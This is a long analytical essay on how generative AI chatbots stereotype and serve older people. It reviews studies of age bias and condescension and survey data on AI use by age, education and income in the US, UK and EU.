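*Double standards of generative AI chatbots* (2026), a paper by Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues in *Big Data & Society*, reports on interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Jasper and Perplexity. In September 2024 the researchers questioned the chatbots much as sociologists interview people. They held one conversation in English with each, using new accounts that appeared to be in the United Kingdom. Among other things, they asked which of the chatbot's functions would be useful to younger and to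 older people. In the researchers' summary, the chatbots offered younger users "tips", creativity and exploration, and older users "assistance", simplification and health guidance.

No younger or older users took part, though. The chatbots were generalising about two groups at an interviewer's request, and they might respond differently to an actual 75-year-old.

The two words don't divide as neatly as the summary suggests. ChatGPT's list for older people included "wellness tips", and its list for younger people included "assistance with research". The topics differed more clearly. The list for older people covered medication, everyday tasks and help with email, while the list for younger people covered studying, games and making things for social media. Perplexity and Copilot drew similar contrasts. Gemini's contrast was weaker, since it also suggested "learning new things" to older people,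 and Jasper gave both groups nearly the same list. These differences between chatbots could be due to chance, because each was tested in only one conversation.

The researchers also described three invented people by the apps they used and asked the chatbots to guess their age and gender. The chatbots often hesitated over gender but readily guessed that someone who liked long phone calls and Facebook was in their fifties or older. Belotti and colleagues see this as a double standard and say companies have taught chatbots to be careful about sexism but not about ageism. That may be right, but a person's choice of apps is probably a better clue to age than to gender, so some of the difference could be reasonable inference.

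### Elderspeak

Elderspeak is the simplified, over-familiar way some people talk to older adults, and it sounds a lot like how adults talk to small children. It can involve a slow sing-song voice, very short sentences, pet names, and "we" in place of "you", as in "Are we ready for our tablets, dear?"

Hong and Choi cite research in which elderspeak from human caregivers made older people less engaged and more likely to resist care. They also cite work on patronising communication as evidence that ageism can lower older people's cognitive performance. They warn that chatbots could imitate elderspeak and put older users off.

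A patronising tone might have less effect when it comes from a chatbot. Typed text has no sing-song voice, and the user can close the window, while someone who depends on a carer for washing and dressing can't walk away. A talking assistant in a care home would be closer to the situation with a human carer.

Hong and Choi did not test for elderspeak, and neither did the story study or the interviews. Claude 3 Opus was condescending towards users described as less educated, so a model could plausibly do something similar with age, but that was an old model and a different group. Researchers could easily test this directly by sending a chatbot the same questions from users aged 35 and 80, then counting the pet names, the praise for ordinary achievements and the facts left out. The missing facts would matter most, because short sentences are fine if the reply contains everything the person needs.

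### Plain wording and talking down

People often need plain wording. For the woman with the wolf videos, "the button with a lock on it" was more useful than "Portrait Orientation Lock", but it would have been just as useful to a 25-year-old who had never heard of the setting. A chatbot could tell from her message that she needed plain words, without knowing her age.

Age is also a poor guide to what a chatbot should simplify. Vocabulary holds up well in old age, so few older people need chatbots to avoid long words. More of them would benefit if a chatbot explained unfamiliar terms like "sync" and gave one step at a time, which it can do without leaving anything out.

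Suppose a 78-year-old retired engineer asks how her pacemaker's battery works. If the chatbot leaves out the chemistry and suggests that she ask her family, it has withheld what she wanted because of a guess about people her age. If it gives the same reduced answer after she asks for a shorter one, it has done as she asked. The same distinction applies to the help in the stories. Enlarging the text for a grandmother who wants to travel alone leaves her in charge, while renovating a father's house without consulting him takes the decision away from him.

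If a chatbot simplifies its answers only on request, some people will be too embarrassed to ask, and a person with dementia may not realise that a simpler answer is available. A chatbot could offer simpler answers to everyone, for instance by asking a user of any age who seems stuck whether to go one step at a time. Users should also be able to return to the full version easily.

### From portrayal to worse service

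A model could portray older people as confused in its stories and still explain online banking well to an 80-year-old. Results from the Llama family suggest that how a model portrays older people may be only loosely connected to how it answers them. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the stories with the biggest age gap in who solves the problem, and Kearney and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was less likely to tell older people to see a doctor. But when Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and two other models, calling the user a "senior citizen" made little difference to factual accuracy. These studies used different versions and different tests, so they can't settle the question, but it would have been hard to predict both the medical advice and the accuracy results from the stories alone.

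Hiring is a clearer example of how a portrayal can affect a judgement. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote CVs for people with male and female names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average and then ranked them lower. Older men got the higher ratings, according to Stanford University (2025), so age worked in men's favour in this test. However, the test involved being assessed by a model, which is different from asking it for help.

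Stereotypes can also reach older people through the data that developers use to build products. The questions GPT-4o wrote about "this tablet thingie" and the sentences GPT-5 wrote about grandchildren were both meant to improve systems for older users. In the speech recognition study, the sentences in an older person's supposed style lowered the error rate slightly, if at all, so a caricature in the training data doesn't always do harm. To find out when it does, a developer could train one assistant on older people's real requests and another on artificial ones, then test both on requests from other older people.

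Chatbots' stereotypes might also keep older people offline by changing what they believe about themselves. Hong and Choi cite research linking negative age stereotypes to lower adoption of digital technology. Sojib and colleagues cite Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models express about as much benevolent ageism as people do, and that ageist statements may have more influence on people who think an AI wrote them. An experiment would be needed to show that this keeps anyone offline. Researchers could randomly give older beginners either an ordinary tutorial on online banking or one that shows older people hesitating over the screen while patient grandsons help them. They could then compare how many people in each group complete a payment and how many still use the service a month later.

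Testing for a link between how a model portrays older people and how it answers them would require both its stories and its answers to users' questions. Researchers could send many models matched requests from users aged 35 and 75 and have people grade the replies without seeing the user's age. If the models with the most stereotyped stories also gave older users the worst answers, that would suggest a link. A more convincing test would be to reduce the stereotypes in one model's stories, through instructions or further training, and see whether its answers to older users improved. If they didn't, less stereotyped stories would still be worth having for their readers, but they wouldn't get older users better answers.

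## Who uses AI, by age, education and income

Most Americans aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, so chatbots' faults don't directly affect them. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and 23% of people aged 65 and over said they ever use chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The figure was 42% at ages 50 to 64, 61% at 30 to 49 and 66% at 18 to 29.

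Low use and poor performance are separate problems, but they could make each other worse, and both could affect older people with little education or money the most.

### What counts as using AI

Estimates of how many Americans over 50 use AI range from 19% to about 80%, mostly because surveys define AI differently. In an online survey that AARP ran in September and October 2025, 19% of people aged 50 and over used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 30% used AI of some kind. A few months later, AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) reported that about 80% had ever used some form of AI. One woman quoted in that report loves using AI on Netflix to get recommendations.

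*How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025), a University of Michigan poll, asked 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 about AI "that you speak or type to". In February 2025, 55% had used it for at least one purpose on a list that included entertainment and health information. Much of this use was by voice. Brewer (2025), who worked on the poll, reports in *Older Americans are using AI* that about half had used a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri in the past year, but only one in four had used a chatbot.

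Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) and the *Public Engagement Survey 2025/2026* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) use a narrower definition. Both measure the use of generative AI (tools that produce text, images or other content) in the previous three months.

| Survey | When | What counted as use | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
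| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Ever use chatbots | US, 65 and over | 23% |
| AARP | September–October 2025 | Use platforms such as ChatGPT | US, 50 and over | 19% |
| University of Michigan | February 2025 | Voice assistant in the past year | US, 50 and over | 51% |
| Eurostat | 2025 | Generative AI in the past three months | EU, 65 to 74 | 7% |
| DSIT | November 2025–March 2026 | Generative AI in the past three months | UK, 75 to 84 | 18% |
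| DSIT | November 2025–March 2026 | Generative AI in the past three months | UK, 85 and over | 8% |

The European figures for young people are as high as the American ones. In the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, and in the UK at least 75% of people in every age group under 45 had.

An age band that starts at 50 combines people in mid-career with people in their nineties, and the EU survey leaves out everyone over 74. The UK survey is the most informative about the very old. It also used paper questionnaires, sent to homes where every resident was expected to be 65 or over. An online survey like AARP's is likely to miss people who are offline and so overstate use.

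The UK figures also show that lack of internet access explains only part of the gap. At ages 75 to 84, 78% of people had been online in the past three months and 18% had used generative AI. Assuming all the AI users were online, nearly three quarters of the non-users were online too. The only age group in which most non-users were offline was 85 and over, where 46% of people had been online.

### Whether the gap is closing

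Older people's use of AI is rising fast. AARP's *Technology adoption continues as older adults integrate tech into daily life* reports that 9% of older Americans used generative AI in 2023 and 18% in 2024. The 2025 figure in the same series is 30%, but AARP describes that simply as AI use. Only 19% used platforms like ChatGPT, so chatbot use may have grown less than these figures suggest.

Pew Research Center has a longer series on ChatGPT alone. Among people aged 65 and over, use rose from 4% in 2023 to 6%, 10% and then 19% in 2026. Few people in this age group in 2026 were under 65 a year earlier, so most of the latest rise must come from people who were already 65 or over taking up ChatGPT.

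Whether the age gap in chatbot use is closing depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who use any chatbot rose from 12% to 23% among those 65 and over, and from 55% to 66% among those aged 18 to 29. The difference between the two groups stayed at 43 points, but the ratio of the younger group's share to the older group's fell from 4.6 to 2.9. The lead of people aged 30 to 49 over the oldest group grew from 29 points to 38.

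In the 2024 survey, Pew Research Center asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which would include someone who tried one once and stopped. In the 2026 survey, it asked whether they ever use one. If anything, this change in wording probably makes the rise look smaller than it was.

Older users are also less confident with chatbots. The percentages imply that about a quarter of users over 65 are extremely or very confident in using them, compared with nearly half of users under 30.

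### Education and income

Across all ages, people with more education use AI more. In the UK, 75% of people with a degree had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 19% of those with no qualifications. In the EU, the figures were 49% for people with high education levels, 26% for those with medium levels and 22% for those with little or no education. According to EU data reported by Euronews (2026), people in the highest-income households are the main users in 22 countries.

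These figures don't show how much education or income matters among older people, because the groups also differ in age. Many people without qualifications are old, which would lower the group's AI use even if schooling made no difference. Teenagers who haven't finished school may raise AI use in the EU's lowest education group, since students are the heaviest users. That could be why Ireland is an exception, with the highest use among people with the least education.

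In the older group, Brewer found that people with more education, higher incomes and better health were more likely to have used voice assistants and home security devices in the past year. The article doesn't give percentages or report the same breakdown for chatbots. The University of Michigan's *Older Michiganders and AI* also found differences by education or income among Michigan residents over 50.

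To separate the effects of age and education, researchers have to compare people who differ in only one of them, usually with a statistical model. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* did this for the use of ChatGPT for health questions. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the odds of having consulted ChatGPT about their health were 5.4 times as high for people aged 18 to 24 as for those aged 45 and over, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 12.3. After adjustment for age, the odds were 2.8 times as high for people with a postgraduate degree as for people with a high-school education or a diploma. Both age and education therefore seem to matter. But the oldest group starts at 45, so the study provides little information about people in their seventies.

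The most detailed attempt to separate age from other characteristics among older people concerns internet use rather than AI. In *Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults*, Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,373 people aged 50 and over in England, most of them interviewed in 2022. The share using the internet at least monthly was 97.7% at ages 50 to 64, 91.1% at 65 to 79 and 65.7% at 80 and over. The researchers then calculated how much these differences shrank after adjusting for other characteristics.

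Three characteristics each explained a noticeable share of the age difference in internet use, between 5.5% and 7.8%: having little education, not being in paid work, and scoring poorly on tests of memory and verbal fluency. All the main characteristics together, including wealth, sex, marital status and health, explained 16.3%. Wealthier people used the internet more, but wealth explained little of the difference between age groups.

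About five sixths of the age difference therefore remained. Crude measures may explain some of this. The analysis divided people into two groups by education and two by wealth, so a person with a secondary-school certificate counted the same as one with a doctorate. Paid work is also hard to separate from age, since few people over 80 have jobs. The data come from a single round of interviews, so they can't show whether the remaining difference is due to ageing or to a cohort effect, such as having retired before offices had computers.

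If AI follows the same pattern, poorer and less educated older people will be the least likely to use it, but differences in schooling will explain only a small part of the gap in use between old and young people.

### Why people don't use it

The most common reason people give for not using AI is that they don't want or need it. In the EU, 64% of people who hadn't used generative AI said the main reason was that they had no need for it, and 14% said they didn't know how to use it. In the UK, where non-users could give several reasons, 44% preferred to do things without AI, 33% worried about privacy or security, 32% didn't know enough about AI and 31% feared it would be inaccurate. These figures cover all ages, but AARP's survey suggests that older people feel much the same, since 59% of those aged 50 and over had no interest in platforms like ChatGPT.

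People who don't use AI because they aren't interested in it are not excluded. A 78-year-old man who likes phoning his bank, and gets what he wants that way, loses nothing by ignoring its chatbot. The same DSIT survey found that 17% of people aged 65 and over don't go online and don't want to, while only 2% don't go online but would like to. It would be rather patronising to count everyone in the first group as a victim of bad design.

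But how much interest people report depends heavily on the question. According to ISPreview (2026), the UK regulator Ofcom found that 68% of adults without home internet weren't interested or felt no need for it, down from 81% the year before. Most of these adults were 65 or over. In Age UK's *Digital Done Right*, only 24% of older people in England who never go online said they had no reason to, while 49% said their computer skills weren't good enough.

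It can also be easier to tell an interviewer "I don't need it" than "I can't do it". Knowles and colleagues lean towards seeing non-use as a choice, and few of their participants blamed eyesight, health or equipment. But they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a lack of interest comes from doubts about one's skills or from beliefs about what people of one's age should do. Among people who rarely or never used the internet, 42% to 49% of each age group said their skills weren't good enough, so their low use doesn't seem to be a free choice.

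Their results for regular internet users may matter more for AI. Among these users, 13% of those aged 50 to 64 said that poor skills kept them from using the internet more, compared with 43% of those aged 80 and over. Many of the oldest users might do more online if it were easier.

*Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026) surveyed 286 people in Britain with an average age of 73, about a third of whom had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Only 14% used generative AI, while 98% used web search, but more than half of those who didn't use AI were willing to try it. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey about technology, and 42% had a university degree, so older people in general are probably less willing. The main obstacles were mistrust and not knowing enough about AI, and a good or bad first experience could change both.

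### How poor performance could widen the gap

If a tool works less well for older people, more of them will fail when they first try it, and some will give up. Companies then have less data from older users, as in the loop that Chu and colleagues describe. Meanwhile, a bank or council that sees most customers using the tool may close its phone line or counter.

Differences in use and in success combine, as in this invented example. Of 1,000 younger people, 60% use a tool once each and 60% of those uses succeed, which gives 360 successful uses. Of 1,000 older people, 25% use it once each and 40% of those uses succeed, which gives 100.

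| Situation | Successes, younger | Successes, older | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 360 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Both groups succeed 60% of the time | 360 | 150 | 2.4 |
| 60% of both groups use the tool | 360 | 240 | 1.5 |

The younger group has 3.6 times as many successes as the older group, because the gaps in use and success rate multiply (2.4 × 1.5 = 3.6). A survey that counted only users would find a ratio of 2.4 and miss the gap in success rate. If the tool worked equally well for everyone, the younger group would still have 2.4 times as many successes, because more of them use it. The ratio would be 1.5 if older people were persuaded to use the tool as much as younger people but it didn't improve, and 360 older people's attempts would fail.

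The gap grows when people give up after a failure. Suppose half of those who fail never try again, whatever their age, and everyone else uses the tool a second time with the same chance of success as before. The younger group falls from 600 users to 480, who have 288 successes. The older group falls from 250 to 175, who have 70. The ratio of younger to older successes is now 4.1, even though both groups are equally likely to give up after a failure.

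The ratio depends heavily on the success rates, and real rates may be much closer together. One recent speech recogniser made slightly fewer errors for people aged 46 to 65 than for those aged 18 to 22. For a tool like that, the ratio would be about 2.4, and failures wouldn't increase it.

People with less education also use AI less, and Claude 3 Opus gave worse answers to users described as less educated. The pattern for income is less clear, since speech recognition errors did not rise steadily as income fell.

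### Which steps researchers have measured

The surveys measure the difference in use well, but they don't measure whether chatbots' failures cause it. They count current users and don't ask who tried a chatbot, got a useless answer and stopped. Knowles and colleagues cite research in which older adults gave up technology for other reasons, including impairment and changes in their social lives and needs.

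*Exploring digital ageism in relation to older people*, a review of 64 publications from the Older People's Commissioner for Wales, describes research suggesting that older people who expect failure or rejection online are less likely to take part. The review does not measure this effect itself. A direct test would follow new chatbot users of different ages, record whether their first ten requests succeeded, and check who was still using the chatbot three months later.

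Some indirect evidence suggests that having few older users can leave developers short of data on older people. Meta had too few speakers over 65 to include them in its Fair-Speech dataset, and training on older voices often improves speech recognisers. But Meta recruited the speakers for that dataset, so the shortage doesn't show that low use of a product left its makers without data.

The shortage could be worse than the gap in user numbers, because older users also seem to use chatbots less often. In the Pew survey, 7% of people over 65 used chatbots every day, compared with 31% of people under 30. Young people were 4.4 times as likely to use chatbots daily and 2.9 times as likely to use them at all, so they probably account for an even larger share of conversations than of users.

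However, a lack of data seems unlikely to be an obstacle for the largest chatbots. The United States has roughly 60 million people aged 65 and over, and 23% of them is well over ten million. A company with even a small share of those users could find plenty of their requests if it looked. The data loop is more plausible for products with few users, languages with few speakers, and people over 85.

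The Welsh report gives the most attention to services moving online. It describes patient portals and online consultation systems that are designed for people with good digital skills and offer few alternatives to people without regular internet access. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some triage systems unintentionally gave lower priority to patients who lacked those skills. These examples come from the literature the report reviews, and most involve ordinary websites and forms, not chatbots.

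In DSIT's survey, 11% of UK adults who had used a government digital service in the past year had found the process too difficult to complete, 10% hadn't understood the instructions and 8% had needed help when none was available. These figures cover all ages and leave out anyone who hadn't used such a service. They don't show how many phone lines or offices have closed, or whether AI contributed to the closures.

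Closures would affect rich and poor differently. A retired solicitor who dislikes computers can pay an accountant to file her tax return, but a man who depends on housing benefit can't pay someone to fill in his online claim, though a daughter or neighbour might do it. Among UK adults who don't use the internet, or who want to use it more, 31% said they could ask someone else to do online tasks for them, and 8% said they had nobody to help.

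A service can also move online and still serve people who stay offline. The Welsh report cites a Canadian code of conduct that requires banks to manage branch closures responsibly and to appoint a "Seniors Champion" to look after older customers' interests. The quality of a bank's chatbot makes little difference to the man who likes phoning his bank if he can still do so.

### How AI could narrow the gap

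Older people may find it easier to talk to a capable model than to use today's websites and apps. Three in five Americans aged 50 and over told AARP that technology isn't designed with their age in mind. To use a menu, people have to know the name of what they want, but a chatbot can often work from a description of the problem, as GPT-4o did in the diary study.

Participants in the British study of information access had trouble phrasing search queries. A chatbot that accepts ordinary sentences could make this easier. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* cites an earlier experiment in which searching for information with a language model made decisions feel less difficult to older people. The paper also notes that studies of older users are very scarce.

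Making a decision easier doesn't always improve it. In that paper's experiment, ChatGPT argued against participants' answers to two moral dilemmas, and on one of them older participants changed their ratings more than younger ones did. The dilemmas had no correct answer, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT misled older people, but a persuasive model could do harm when it is wrong. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian-speaking adults, found that older users relied on generative AI for facts more than any other age group did, although they had the weakest digital skills for checking its answers.

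Voice could help people who find typing hard. In the Michigan poll, twice as many older Americans had used a voice assistant as had used a chatbot, and 80% of voice assistant users said it helped them live independently and safely at home. Many of the assistants in use in early 2025 were much less capable than current chatbots, so there may be considerable demand for a voice assistant that understands complicated requests. More people would depend on such an assistant, so recognition errors and interruptions would matter more.

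AI also reaches older people through products they already use. In the Pew survey, 38% of people over 65 said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which require no new account or skill. Another 14% weren't sure whether they read them. Only 23% use chatbots, so counting chatbot users understates how many older people get answers from AI.

Free, built-in tools are probably the best way to reach older people with little money. AARP asked people aged 50 and over about tasks that AI might do for them, such as simplifying health information or sending reminders about bills. For the tasks that ranked highest, most would use AI only if it were free or covered by insurance, and generally fewer than one in five would pay for it themselves. If the systems that best understand vague or halting requests require a subscription, the older people who can afford one will benefit first.
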